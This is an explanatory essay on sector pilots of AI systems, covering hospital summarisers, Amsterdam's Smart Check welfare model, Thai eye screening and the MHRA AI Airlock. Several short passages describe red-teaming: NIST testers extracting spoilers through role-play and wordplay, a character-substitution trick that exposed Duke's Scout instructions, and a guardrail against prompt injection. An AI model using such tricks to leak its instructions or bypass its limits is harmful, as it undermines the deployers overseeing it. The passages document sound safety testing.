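# Sector-specific pilot testing of AI systems

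## What a sector pilot is

A sector pilot is a limited, observed trial of an AI system on the real work of one field, such as medicine, banking, welfare or policing. An organisation runs one to decide whether to use the system and, if so, how. Many recent pilots test large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in response to written prompts.

Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises medical reports for its doctors. The LLM is only one part of the application, which also includes the hospital's instructions to the model, the records it draws on and the link to the hospital's record system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the firm that built it. The intended purpose is the system's stated job and stated users, such as summarising radiology reports for ward doctors. A summary that suits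 a ward doctor may be useless to a patient, so good results for one purpose are weak evidence of good results for another.

A trial counts as a sector pilot when it meets four conditions. The system performs a real task from one field. Real staff use it, or it processes real cases. The organisers limit the trial's scale and duration. Whether the organisation continues depends on the result. A pilot of the summariser might run on two wards for eight weeks, with a written rule that the hospital will stop if doctors find a dangerous omission in more than 1% of summaries.

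The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a similar concept, "testing in real-world conditions", as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. It also describes a testing plan that sets out the aims, method, places, people and period of the test. This testing informs a narrower decision than a sector pilot does, because it has to help establish whether the system conforms to the Act. A hospital usually also wants to know whether the summaries are useful to its doctors.

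### How it differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems outside a particular workplace. The hospital might use a benchmark of medical summaries to choose its model, but the scores would come from tests on somebody else's reports, without the hospital's own abbreviations or the link to its record system. In Singapore's assurance pilot, which matched deployers with specialist testing firms, participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

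*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out an exercise planned by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The exercise included red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules, and field testing, which means observing ordinary people as they use a system for a realistic task. In one scenario, an application is meant to discuss a television series without giving away anything past a chosen episode. Model testers would run scripted dialogues to check that it worked as claimed, and red teamers would try to extract spoilers through role-play and wordplay. Field testers would use the application and then report how much they thought it had revealed, for comparison with the judgement of trained assessors. NIST called this a pilot, but it was testing a method of measurement,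 with spoilers standing in for dangerous information, and no deployer was relying on the results to make a decision.

A proof of concept shows that something can work at all, generally on a few cases that its builders chose. An audit checks a system or an organisation against existing requirements, as the AI Act's conformity assessment does for high-risk systems. An auditor could pass the summariser on its documentation and logging before any doctor had used it. A pilot is partly a way for the hospital to find out what the requirements should have been.

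A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator works with firms testing new products under agreed limits. It may or may not include a pilot. The EU's AI Act provides for real-world testing in sandboxes only "where appropriate", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Some sandboxes offer only legal guidance, while the one run by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, allowed tests alongside doctors in working clinical settings, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

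A randomised trial uses chance to decide who works with the system and who works without it, or the order in which each person does both, so that the organisers can attribute a difference in results to the system. Many pilots have no such comparison, but some do, so one exercise can be both a pilot and a randomised trial.

Duke University's health system did nearly all of them with a single application, Scout, which searches one patient's record and produces an answer with a citation for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Duke ran in seven specialties from September to December 2025, in which Scout cut the time per task by 37.6 percent. A limited launch began on 22 September, while the trial was still running, and reached 213 staff by the end of the year. Early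 in 2026, security testers failed to extract data across patients, but a character-substitution trick revealed more of Scout's instructions than Duke intended. Duke kept widening access in the meantime. The team defined its stages only in retrospect, so a pilot can look more orderly in a published account than it was.

### The usual stages

Most pilots expose more people to the system as confidence grows. They usually start with tests on past cases, then move to a shadow run, then to live use with every output reviewed, and finally to live use with only a sample reviewed.

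**Tests on past cases** are cheap and cannot directly harm a patient. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a real counterpart of the imaginary summariser, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The tool extracts eight facts from colonoscopy and tissue reports, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up in line with US guidelines. The consultancy SoftServe compared its output on about 100 anonymised reports with answers from specialists, which took roughly 30 hours. Because several criteria can lead to the same advice, the tool sometimes reached the right recommendation from a wrong fact, an error that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

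The main danger at this stage is false confidence, though copying records can also put privacy at risk. SoftServe concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. The choice of cases matters too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary on 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, all lasting three to six days. That test could not show a hospital how the summaries would compare for a patient who had been on the ward for a month.

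In a **shadow run**, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but its output does not affect them. Medical researchers also call this a silent trial or silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). Live data sometimes differ from the data the builders tested on, and a shadow run can reveal this.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case from Toronto, involving a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past cases the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The team then tested the model on 523 kidneys from live clinics in late 2020, without using its predictions to guide treatment. It scored 0.50, and at its working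 threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was a change in file format from JPEG to PNG, and when the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. The team had also suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but adjusting for age and for left or right kidney barely helped.

Shadow runs work outside medicine too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness within a year, while officials kept awarding rental assistance through their existing process. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 people on the list received assistance, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. A risk peculiar to shadow runs is that the organisers may have a useful warning and not act on it. That concern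 is limited here, because 78 of the 100 did not use the services and nobody could know beforehand who would.

The bigger limitation of silent deployment is that staff never see the output, so they never react to it. *High Time for Pathology AI* says that silent deployment can test diagnostic performance, delays and failure modes, but cannot directly show that anyone's workload fell. Practice also varies a great deal. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review of silent trials found a lack of clear guidelines for running them.

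**Live use with every output reviewed** keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve each output before it takes effect. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind on a 24-bed unit. For ten weeks from August 2025, eleven physicians received draft discharge summaries by email each morning and could use or ignore them. They used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges. They believed that each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at most, too small to distinguish from chance with so few doctors. Their burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. A shadow run could not have detected this fall, but the pilot had no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes.

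The physicians also gave feedback on 100 summaries, noting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They judged 88 to have no potential for harm and one to be likely to cause moderate harm. These figures over-represent the drafts that doctors used, because they commented on 40 percent of those and only 7 percent of the ones they ignored. One Stanford physician found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays, the group that the San Francisco test had left out.

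The new risk is that an AI error can now reach a patient if the reviewer misses it. People tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, which is called automation bias. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives an example of an error a reviewer has to catch. An AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate".

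**Live use with samples reviewed** is the next stage, because reading every output takes a lot of work. Changi wanted large-scale use without manual review of every case. When reviewers check only a sample, the hospital can learn how useful the tool is without the work of checking everything, and it has enough cases for rare errors to appear. However, most of those errors will fall outside the sample. If the summariser handles 200 reports a day and gets one in fifty badly wrong, it produces four bad summaries a day. Reviewers who read one in twenty will come across a bad one about every five days.

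A sample with no errors also doesn't prove that the system makes none. Duke's manual review of 187 Scout claims found nothing fabricated. A common rule of thumb for such samples divides three by the sample size to get the upper limit on the true rate at 95 percent confidence, which here is 1.6 percent. Even a low rate could produce many fabricated claims, because Scout's users completed 80,465 tasks in eleven months. As a partial remedy, SoftServe suggested sending outputs with low confidence scores to a person. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that organisers should set stopping criteria before a limited rollout.

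### Borderline cases

An employer gives 500 staff a general chatbot for three months and then surveys them. The users are real, the trial has limits, and the employer may well use the survey to decide whether to buy the chatbot, but this is not a sector pilot because it doesn't test a specific task. If one person drafts emails and another looks up drug doses, the employer can learn little about either job from their average satisfaction. The trial would become a sector pilot if the employer chose a job and checked how well people do it with the chatbot. A sector pilot can still cover a wide range of requests. Scout's users entered 46,485 distinct prompts, but each task concerned a single patient's record, and a reviewer could check the answer against that record.

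A vendor demonstration on customer data is harder to classify. The cases are real, but the demonstration is still a proof of concept if the vendor picks them and the customer has not decided what result would lead it to reject the system. The Changi exercise resembled such a demonstration because it used old reports, a secure test environment and an outside firm. It was the first stage of a pilot, however, because the hospital prepared the reports and the correct answers, and wanted to know whether automated checks could replace manual review. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the hospital decided.

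Some "pilots" already serve everyone. If every report in the hospital goes through the summariser, nothing limits the scale, and the only decision left is whether to withdraw a tool that people have come to rely on. The AI Act calls supplying a system for first use "putting into service", and real-world testing falls outside that term only if it is temporary and meets further conditions. A small study of such a system can still be useful. The evaluation that caught the word "severe" collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians, but the feature was already spreading nationally. Even a proper pilot may not settle whether a tool stays in use. Stanford's ended in October 2025, and the tool stayed in routine use for six more months, until Stanford replaced it with a similar product from its record-system supplier.

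### Early history

Hospitals were already trying out diagnostic software in the 1970s. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates the clinical use of a Leeds University program for acute abdominal pain to 1971. An early pilot in European AI policy tested a questionnaire rather than an AI system, so it was not a sector pilot by the definition above. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI (among them human oversight, transparency and accountability) and a list of questions for checking a system against them, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. The group piloted the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part through an online survey, an exchange of good practice and in-depth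 interviews, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The final version of the list, the AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), notes that there were fifty interviews with companies. The feedback showed the group where the list still needed tailoring to particular contexts.

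## Why general principles are not enough

The expert group's seven requirements apply to a hospital and a welfare office alike, which is why its list needed tailoring. The case for doing that tailoring through a pilot rests on five premises:

1. A principle such as fairness or oversight does not settle which design or threshold satisfies it.
2. What settles it includes facts about the users, data, work and law of the setting.
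3. Some of these facts appear only when the system handles real cases.
4. A limited trial reveals them at less risk than full use does.
5. The organisation that runs the trial will act on what it learns.

If these five claims hold, a deployer that takes a principle seriously should usually try a system on a small scale before using it widely. All five are open to objection. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, is a good case for testing them because the city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own records.

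### Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Over six years the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the affair in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people from falling into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

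In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their cases. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

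The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from individual inputs or pairs of inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports gives this threshold in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of the journalists' audit. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one enforcement employee then checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and someone from a different department made the decision.

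The city also did most of what general guidance recommends. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted Deloitte and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. Even Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the project, acknowledged that the city had used the whole responsible-AI tool kit. Smart Check still did not work, which suggests that principles and checklists are not enough.

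### Several kinds of fairness

Amsterdam wanted the model to treat groups equally, but there are several ways to measure equal treatment, and they conflict. Lighthouse Reports gives four of them for the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
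| False positive share: share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

No adjustment is likely to make the groups equal on all four measures. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. Calculated from the table, that proportion was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city equalized the false positive share at 15 percent, the false positive rate would be 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants. That gap closes only if the two proportions match or the model never flags anyone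 wrongly.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that this harm should fall equally on each group. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. Another city could reasonably prefer that measure because it thinks a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group.

A critic could answer that the principles are too vague, and that more exact ones would remove the choice. The Dutch standards body NEN came close to providing one in June 2026, when it published NTA 8047, a voluntary guideline for profiling algorithms. One of its minimum requirements is demographic parity, also called statistical parity. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from TNO, a research institute that helped write the guideline, gives the example that if 10 percent of the population has a migration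 background, roughly 10 percent of the people an algorithm selects should have one too. The original Smart Check did badly on that test, and the city could have found this out without a pilot.

But under the guideline a large deviation is only a warning, and the organisation must justify the deviation or correct it. What counts as a justification depends on the case. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology, who studied these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that a metric can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it, or which population to use for comparison, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. A detailed guideline therefore narrows the range of acceptable designs but leaves more than one to choose from. The Dutch interior ministry seems to agree, because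 it wants to run pilots of NTA 8047 to see how it works in practice, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026).

### Facts about the setting

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's city council, thought the process had obscured the important questions, such as what bias is and when profiling is justified. IJmker saw these as political or ethical questions that no one can answer by ticking a box. This is a problem for anyone who expects local facts to settle what fairness requires, because no fact about Amsterdam shows that a false positive share is a better measure than a false discovery rate.

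After the city decided to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, it still had to find out how its caseworkers were spreading it. The team therefore ran the same bias test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. If the city had required only that the model be no worse than current practice, the result would have differed by group.

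The threshold also depended on local facts. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", because they came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. A cut-off that looks sensible on the training data can therefore flag far too many people in ordinary use, and the city could not have used a principle of fairness to determine whether 0.56 was too low. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. If caseworkers had treated one group more harshly in the past, the model could have learned to do the same.

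The harm an error does also depends on the laws that apply where the AI system is used. After the investigation came out, a spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the national welfare system obliges municipalities to punish people, and that the city had reached the limits of its freedom to do otherwise. The same false alarm would do less harm in a welfare system that let people correct an honest mistake without a penalty.

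### From early tests to live use

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

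The team responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This weakened the model's learned link between being worth investigating and the characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups were almost equal. The model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city claimed in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

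In the 2023 live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The audit found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations, and that the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than those flagged by caseworkers.

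An invented example shows how removing one bias can create another. Suppose there are 400 applicants with nothing to investigate, 100 in each of four groups. The first model relies heavily on the number of past addresses, which in this example is higher among non-Dutch applicants. After the city reweights the data, the model relies less on addresses and more on irregular income, which is more common here among women.

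| Group of 100 | Wrong flags before | Wrong flags after |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch men | 10 | 10 |
| Dutch women | 10 | 20 |
| Non-Dutch men | 20 | 10 |
| Non-Dutch women | 20 | 20 |

Before the change, the model wrongly flags 60 applicants. Of these, 20 are Dutch and 40 are non-Dutch, while 30 are men and 30 are women. Relying less on addresses removes ten wrong flags each from non-Dutch men and non-Dutch women, and relying more on income adds ten each to Dutch women and non-Dutch women. Anyone who checked only nationality would conclude that the model had become fair, because Dutch and non-Dutch applicants now have 30 wrong flags each, but the total is still 60, and women now have 40 of them and men 20.

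Something similar happened to parents in the real data. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. De Zwart had warned officials before the pilot that reweighting might help migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to groups such as women with a migration background.

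That warning is part of a good case that these problems could have been exposed without real use. The mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications was visible from the start, and Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the threshold would easily have fixed the excess flags. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. De Zwart had foreseen the kind of problem that might arise, but tests on existing data had suggested that the nationality gap was gone, and new applications then showed a gap in the opposite direction.

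So real cases revealed something that earlier work had missed, but testing on them did not need to have real consequences. The Toronto kidney model failed in a shadow run, and the MHRA's AI Airlock also compared offline results with live ones. Another shadow run in Amsterdam, with the reweighted model and new applications, might have exposed the reversal without sending anyone to an investigator. Live use was necessary only to learn how staff would respond to the flags.

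### The risk to applicants

Calling the exercise a pilot makes little difference to someone under investigation. The investigator can still ask for bank statements, and a much-needed payment may still arrive late. Smart Check's trial was also less limited than the word "pilot" suggests. According to the audit, the model checked all incoming applications from June to August 2023 (the city's register gives April to July), so the main limit was time. Because the model flagged more people than expected, the trial probably caused some investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

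Putting a faulty system into full use is much riskier than testing it in a limited trial. The Dutch probation service uses an algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year to help assess the risk of reoffending, and DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that justice ministry inspectors had found the service's algorithms to be full of errors. The child care scandal went on for six years. Amsterdam's trial covered nearly 1,600 applications in a few months, with several employees between the model and any decision, and officials looked for bias from the first day. A silent run carries less risk than a limited trial and ought to come first wherever it can answer the question. Limiting the number of cases also doesn't settle what the city owes the people in them, including consent and redress.

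### Whether the city acted

An organisation that has spent years on a system has reasons to interpret its results favourably. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results were necessarily a reason to scrap Smart Check, and the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. The city's account of the evaluation, on openresearch.amsterdam, is also much more positive than the journalists'. The city reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

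The audit's version deserves more weight because the journalists published their code and the aggregate figures, while the city's summary gives no numbers. But the audit also has limits, since the city ran the tests itself because European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The pilot's design made the disagreement harder to settle. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a human reviewed each application alongside the model.

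In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that the pilot would end because the city could not be sure of meeting its condition that the model not discriminate unintentionally. The city council agreed the following April. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, although the city warned that the total was an estimate because existing teams had done much of the work.

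Other Dutch authorities have a mixed record. The municipality of Nissewaard gave up its own algorithm after TNO found that it produced different results from the same input, according to a ministerial answer in the papers of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it suspended the model only after the journalists had investigated it. A pilot therefore cannot ensure that an operator will act on its findings, because that depends on the operator. There was more reason to expect action in Amsterdam because the city had set a condition on discrimination, and a politician answerable to the council, rather than a member of the project team, made the decision.

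Even so, the city acted on only part of what it had learned. It went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the move "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

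### Whether the system should exist

Someone could accept all five premises and still think that Amsterdam should never have run the pilot. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, held roughly this view. It heard the city's plan in late 2021 and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The council argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

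The city treated the objection to the project as advice on its design, removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Its later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credit the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, but Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "Everyone was against it." Elected councillors also had little chance to stop the pilot, since they learned of it only in the month the city planned to start it.

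The council's objection concerns the premise of Amsterdam's pilot. The pilot tested whether the model was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, on the assumption that the city should be scoring applicants at all. Even if Smart Check had made no errors, the city would still have been searching every applicant's personal data to find a small minority, and no result of the pilot could show whether that was acceptable. The trial also compared the model only with the caseworkers. De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm that looked for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, and IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion of spending the money on staff to contact people in person.

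The best reply is that the city stopped the project because of the pilot's results on real applications. Despite de Zwart's earlier warnings, the project had continued for about 20 months after the Participation Council's letter. The results also had some bearing on the council's complaint, because whether an intrusion is proportionate depends partly on what it achieves, and the audit found that Smart Check was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. When de Zwart formally advised the city to stop in November 2023, one of the two main reasons was that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated that the algorithm was necessary or useful.

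I find this reply convincing only up to a point.

It depends on the pilot having failed. If the model had done well, the same kind of evidence would have supported keeping it, and the council's objection would have remained unanswered.

Other institutions can answer that objection without a pilot. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that in 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that organisations deciding whether to build a tool work through a series of questions about whether its predictive task is legitimate. Amnesty International (2026) would go further and ban risk profiling in social security, arguing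 that data about people are never objective and that no technical method can correct for past injustice.

Weerts has some sympathy with Amnesty's position but thinks such systems should be possible in some cases if governments do the work properly, though Weerts doubts they are worth the expense. Pilots can provide evidence on whether they are. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) notes that there is little published evidence that risk profiling works in practice, and a trial as open as Amsterdam's adds to the published evidence. But before a trial starts, people with the power to refuse it must be asked whether the system is legitimate. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise. The city abolished it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the notice from Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). Its successor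 is also an advisory council. It has up to twelve seats, at least six of them reserved for welfare clients or representatives of their organisations, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

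## Fitness for use

A system is fit for use if it does a specified job adequately when specified users work with it under real conditions. The deployer still has to find out whether this is true after the people with the power to refuse the system have let it go ahead.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right on some set of cases, is only part of fitness for use. An accurate system can still be unfit because it is slow, turns away difficult cases, or makes a few errors that are all dangerous. General capability differs from both accuracy and fitness. It is what a model can do across many kinds of task, which benchmarks are meant to measure. A model that can prove theorems may still write a poor note of a ten-minute appointment in which three people talk at once. Extra capability can also make a system less fit for a narrow job, because the system can do more things that nobody asked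 for.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening model in Thailand is an early and well-documented example. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in Thai clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the images to specialists, who may take weeks to reply. Google's model read the photographs within minutes and had matched specialists in earlier tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at eleven clinics that were using the model or preparing to (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

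In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses submitted, or 21 percent, because their quality was too low. Google had set a high standard so that the model would not assess blurred images. But many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and the study's rules required a referral to a specialist whenever an image was rejected. Patients with healthy eyes could therefore face a long, unnecessary trip, and nurses were annoyed when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

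An accuracy score that covers only accepted images doesn't reflect how often the model rejects images. If a model rejects 21 percent of images and is right on 95 percent of the rest, it answers correctly for only about 75 of every 100.

The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist first looked at a rejected image alongside the patient's records. This made the service more usable without changing the model. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a later study that followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists grading the same images caught 84.8 percent. In 2024 Google licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, with a goal of six million screenings over ten years.

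### Intended purpose in the law

Medical device law in Great Britain already has a term for a product's "stated job", which is its intended purpose. This is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions and in advertising, according to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The intended purpose determines whether the product counts as a medical device. If it does, the purpose also helps to determine its risk class, from I to III, and therefore how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Manufacturers can generally certify Class I software themselves, but from Class IIa upwards they need certification from an outside body.

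Nobody can show that a device is safe in general, so the law requires proof that it is safe for a particular use. This makes sense for a product with a fixed function, such as a thermometer. An LLM is harder to restrict to its stated use. Software that can summarise a consultation can also suggest a diagnosis, whether or not a user asks for one. Its behaviour can also change when the manufacturer rewrites its instructions or a supplier updates the underlying model.

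The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on software that listens to consultations and writes them up shows how far the law still relies on what manufacturers claim. A product that only summarises the conversation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, but a product with the same functions is one if the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". It is still a medical device if the manufacturer adds a disclaimer but makes medical claims elsewhere. Unintended outputs don't in themselves give a product a new purpose, although the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against them.

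The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that similar tools may face different rules because they are marketed differently. The college argues that a summary involves judgements about what matters, so it can influence a decision even when it isn't advertised as doing so. It also notes that suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified products.

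The MHRA's reliance on manufacturers' claims is partly reasonable. Software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts may help them make decisions, but a rule that made every useful document a medical device would cover a great deal of office software. Claims also affect how much people rely on a product, so a manufacturer should have to prove what it advertises. This justifies extra duties for manufacturers that make medical claims, but it does much less to explain why an identical product should escape scrutiny when its manufacturer makes none. A hospital should therefore infer very little about a product's fitness from its legal status, and it has more reason to test a note-taker that no device regulator oversees.

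The rules may still change. The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, as Robinson (2026) reported in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*.

### The AI Airlock

The MHRA created the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, to find out where rules like these give trouble on actual products. The pilot began in spring 2024. About 40 developers applied during a two-week window that autumn, and MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five. One went into administration, so four finished in March 2025:

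- Philips generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports with an LLM and tried out ways of judging their quality.
- AutoMedica put 436 medical questions to a system that looks up official guidelines before it answers. The system invented nothing, while a baseline model did so 23 times.
- OncoFlow compared ways of explaining a cancer model's output to different audiences.
- Newton's Tree monitored the use of radiology AI at two hospitals.

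The Airlock has three testing environments. In the simulation environment, experts discuss a product and some scenarios around a table. In the virtual environment, the developer runs the product offline on real or artificial data. In the real-world environment, the product goes through a shadow run in or alongside its normal setting. The label "real-world" is loose because, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), this environment could include tests on old or artificial data in phase 2.

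Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with some analysis finishing later. It drew 51 applications, 76 percent of them from micro and small businesses. The MHRA chose seven candidates and grouped them by problem so that it could see the same difficulty in more than one product. The first group, TORTUS and Numan, covered intended purpose. The second, PANProfiler and Octopath, which both analyse images of tissue, covered how to measure the performance of diagnostic tests. The third covered monitoring products and updating them after release, and included NHS England's discharge summariser, the eye-disease model Eye2Gene and the skin-lesion tool DeepX. TORTUS, PANProfiler and the NHS summariser went through all three environments, and the other four were examined only in workshops.

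Each problem had its own workshop in February 2026, attended by regulators, clinicians, patient representatives, academics and developers. They discussed general questions together and then split up to work on one product each. An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found that participants valued the exchange, though some thought the sessions were too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. Technical experts wanted six to twelve months for testing, rather than the five or so that phase 2 had allowed.

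The Airlock is an unusual trial because its results mainly inform the regulator's guidance, and no hospital was waiting for them before deciding whether to buy. The candidates also ran and analysed their own tests, which matters a good deal in the TORTUS case. A third phase opened in October 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

### TORTUS: the note-taker

TORTUS transcribes a consultation, and an LLM drafts the clinician's note from the transcript and any further information the clinician types into a "context box". The clinician must review the draft before it goes into the patient's record. The tool's stated purpose covers notes and letters and excludes replacing a professional's decisions on diagnosis or treatment.

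The application has two safeguards. The Context Guardrail checks the context the clinician types and tries to block prompt injection, which means instructions that would manipulate the model into acting outside its job. The Shell compares the finished draft with the transcript and the typed context, then removes or revises anything they don't support.

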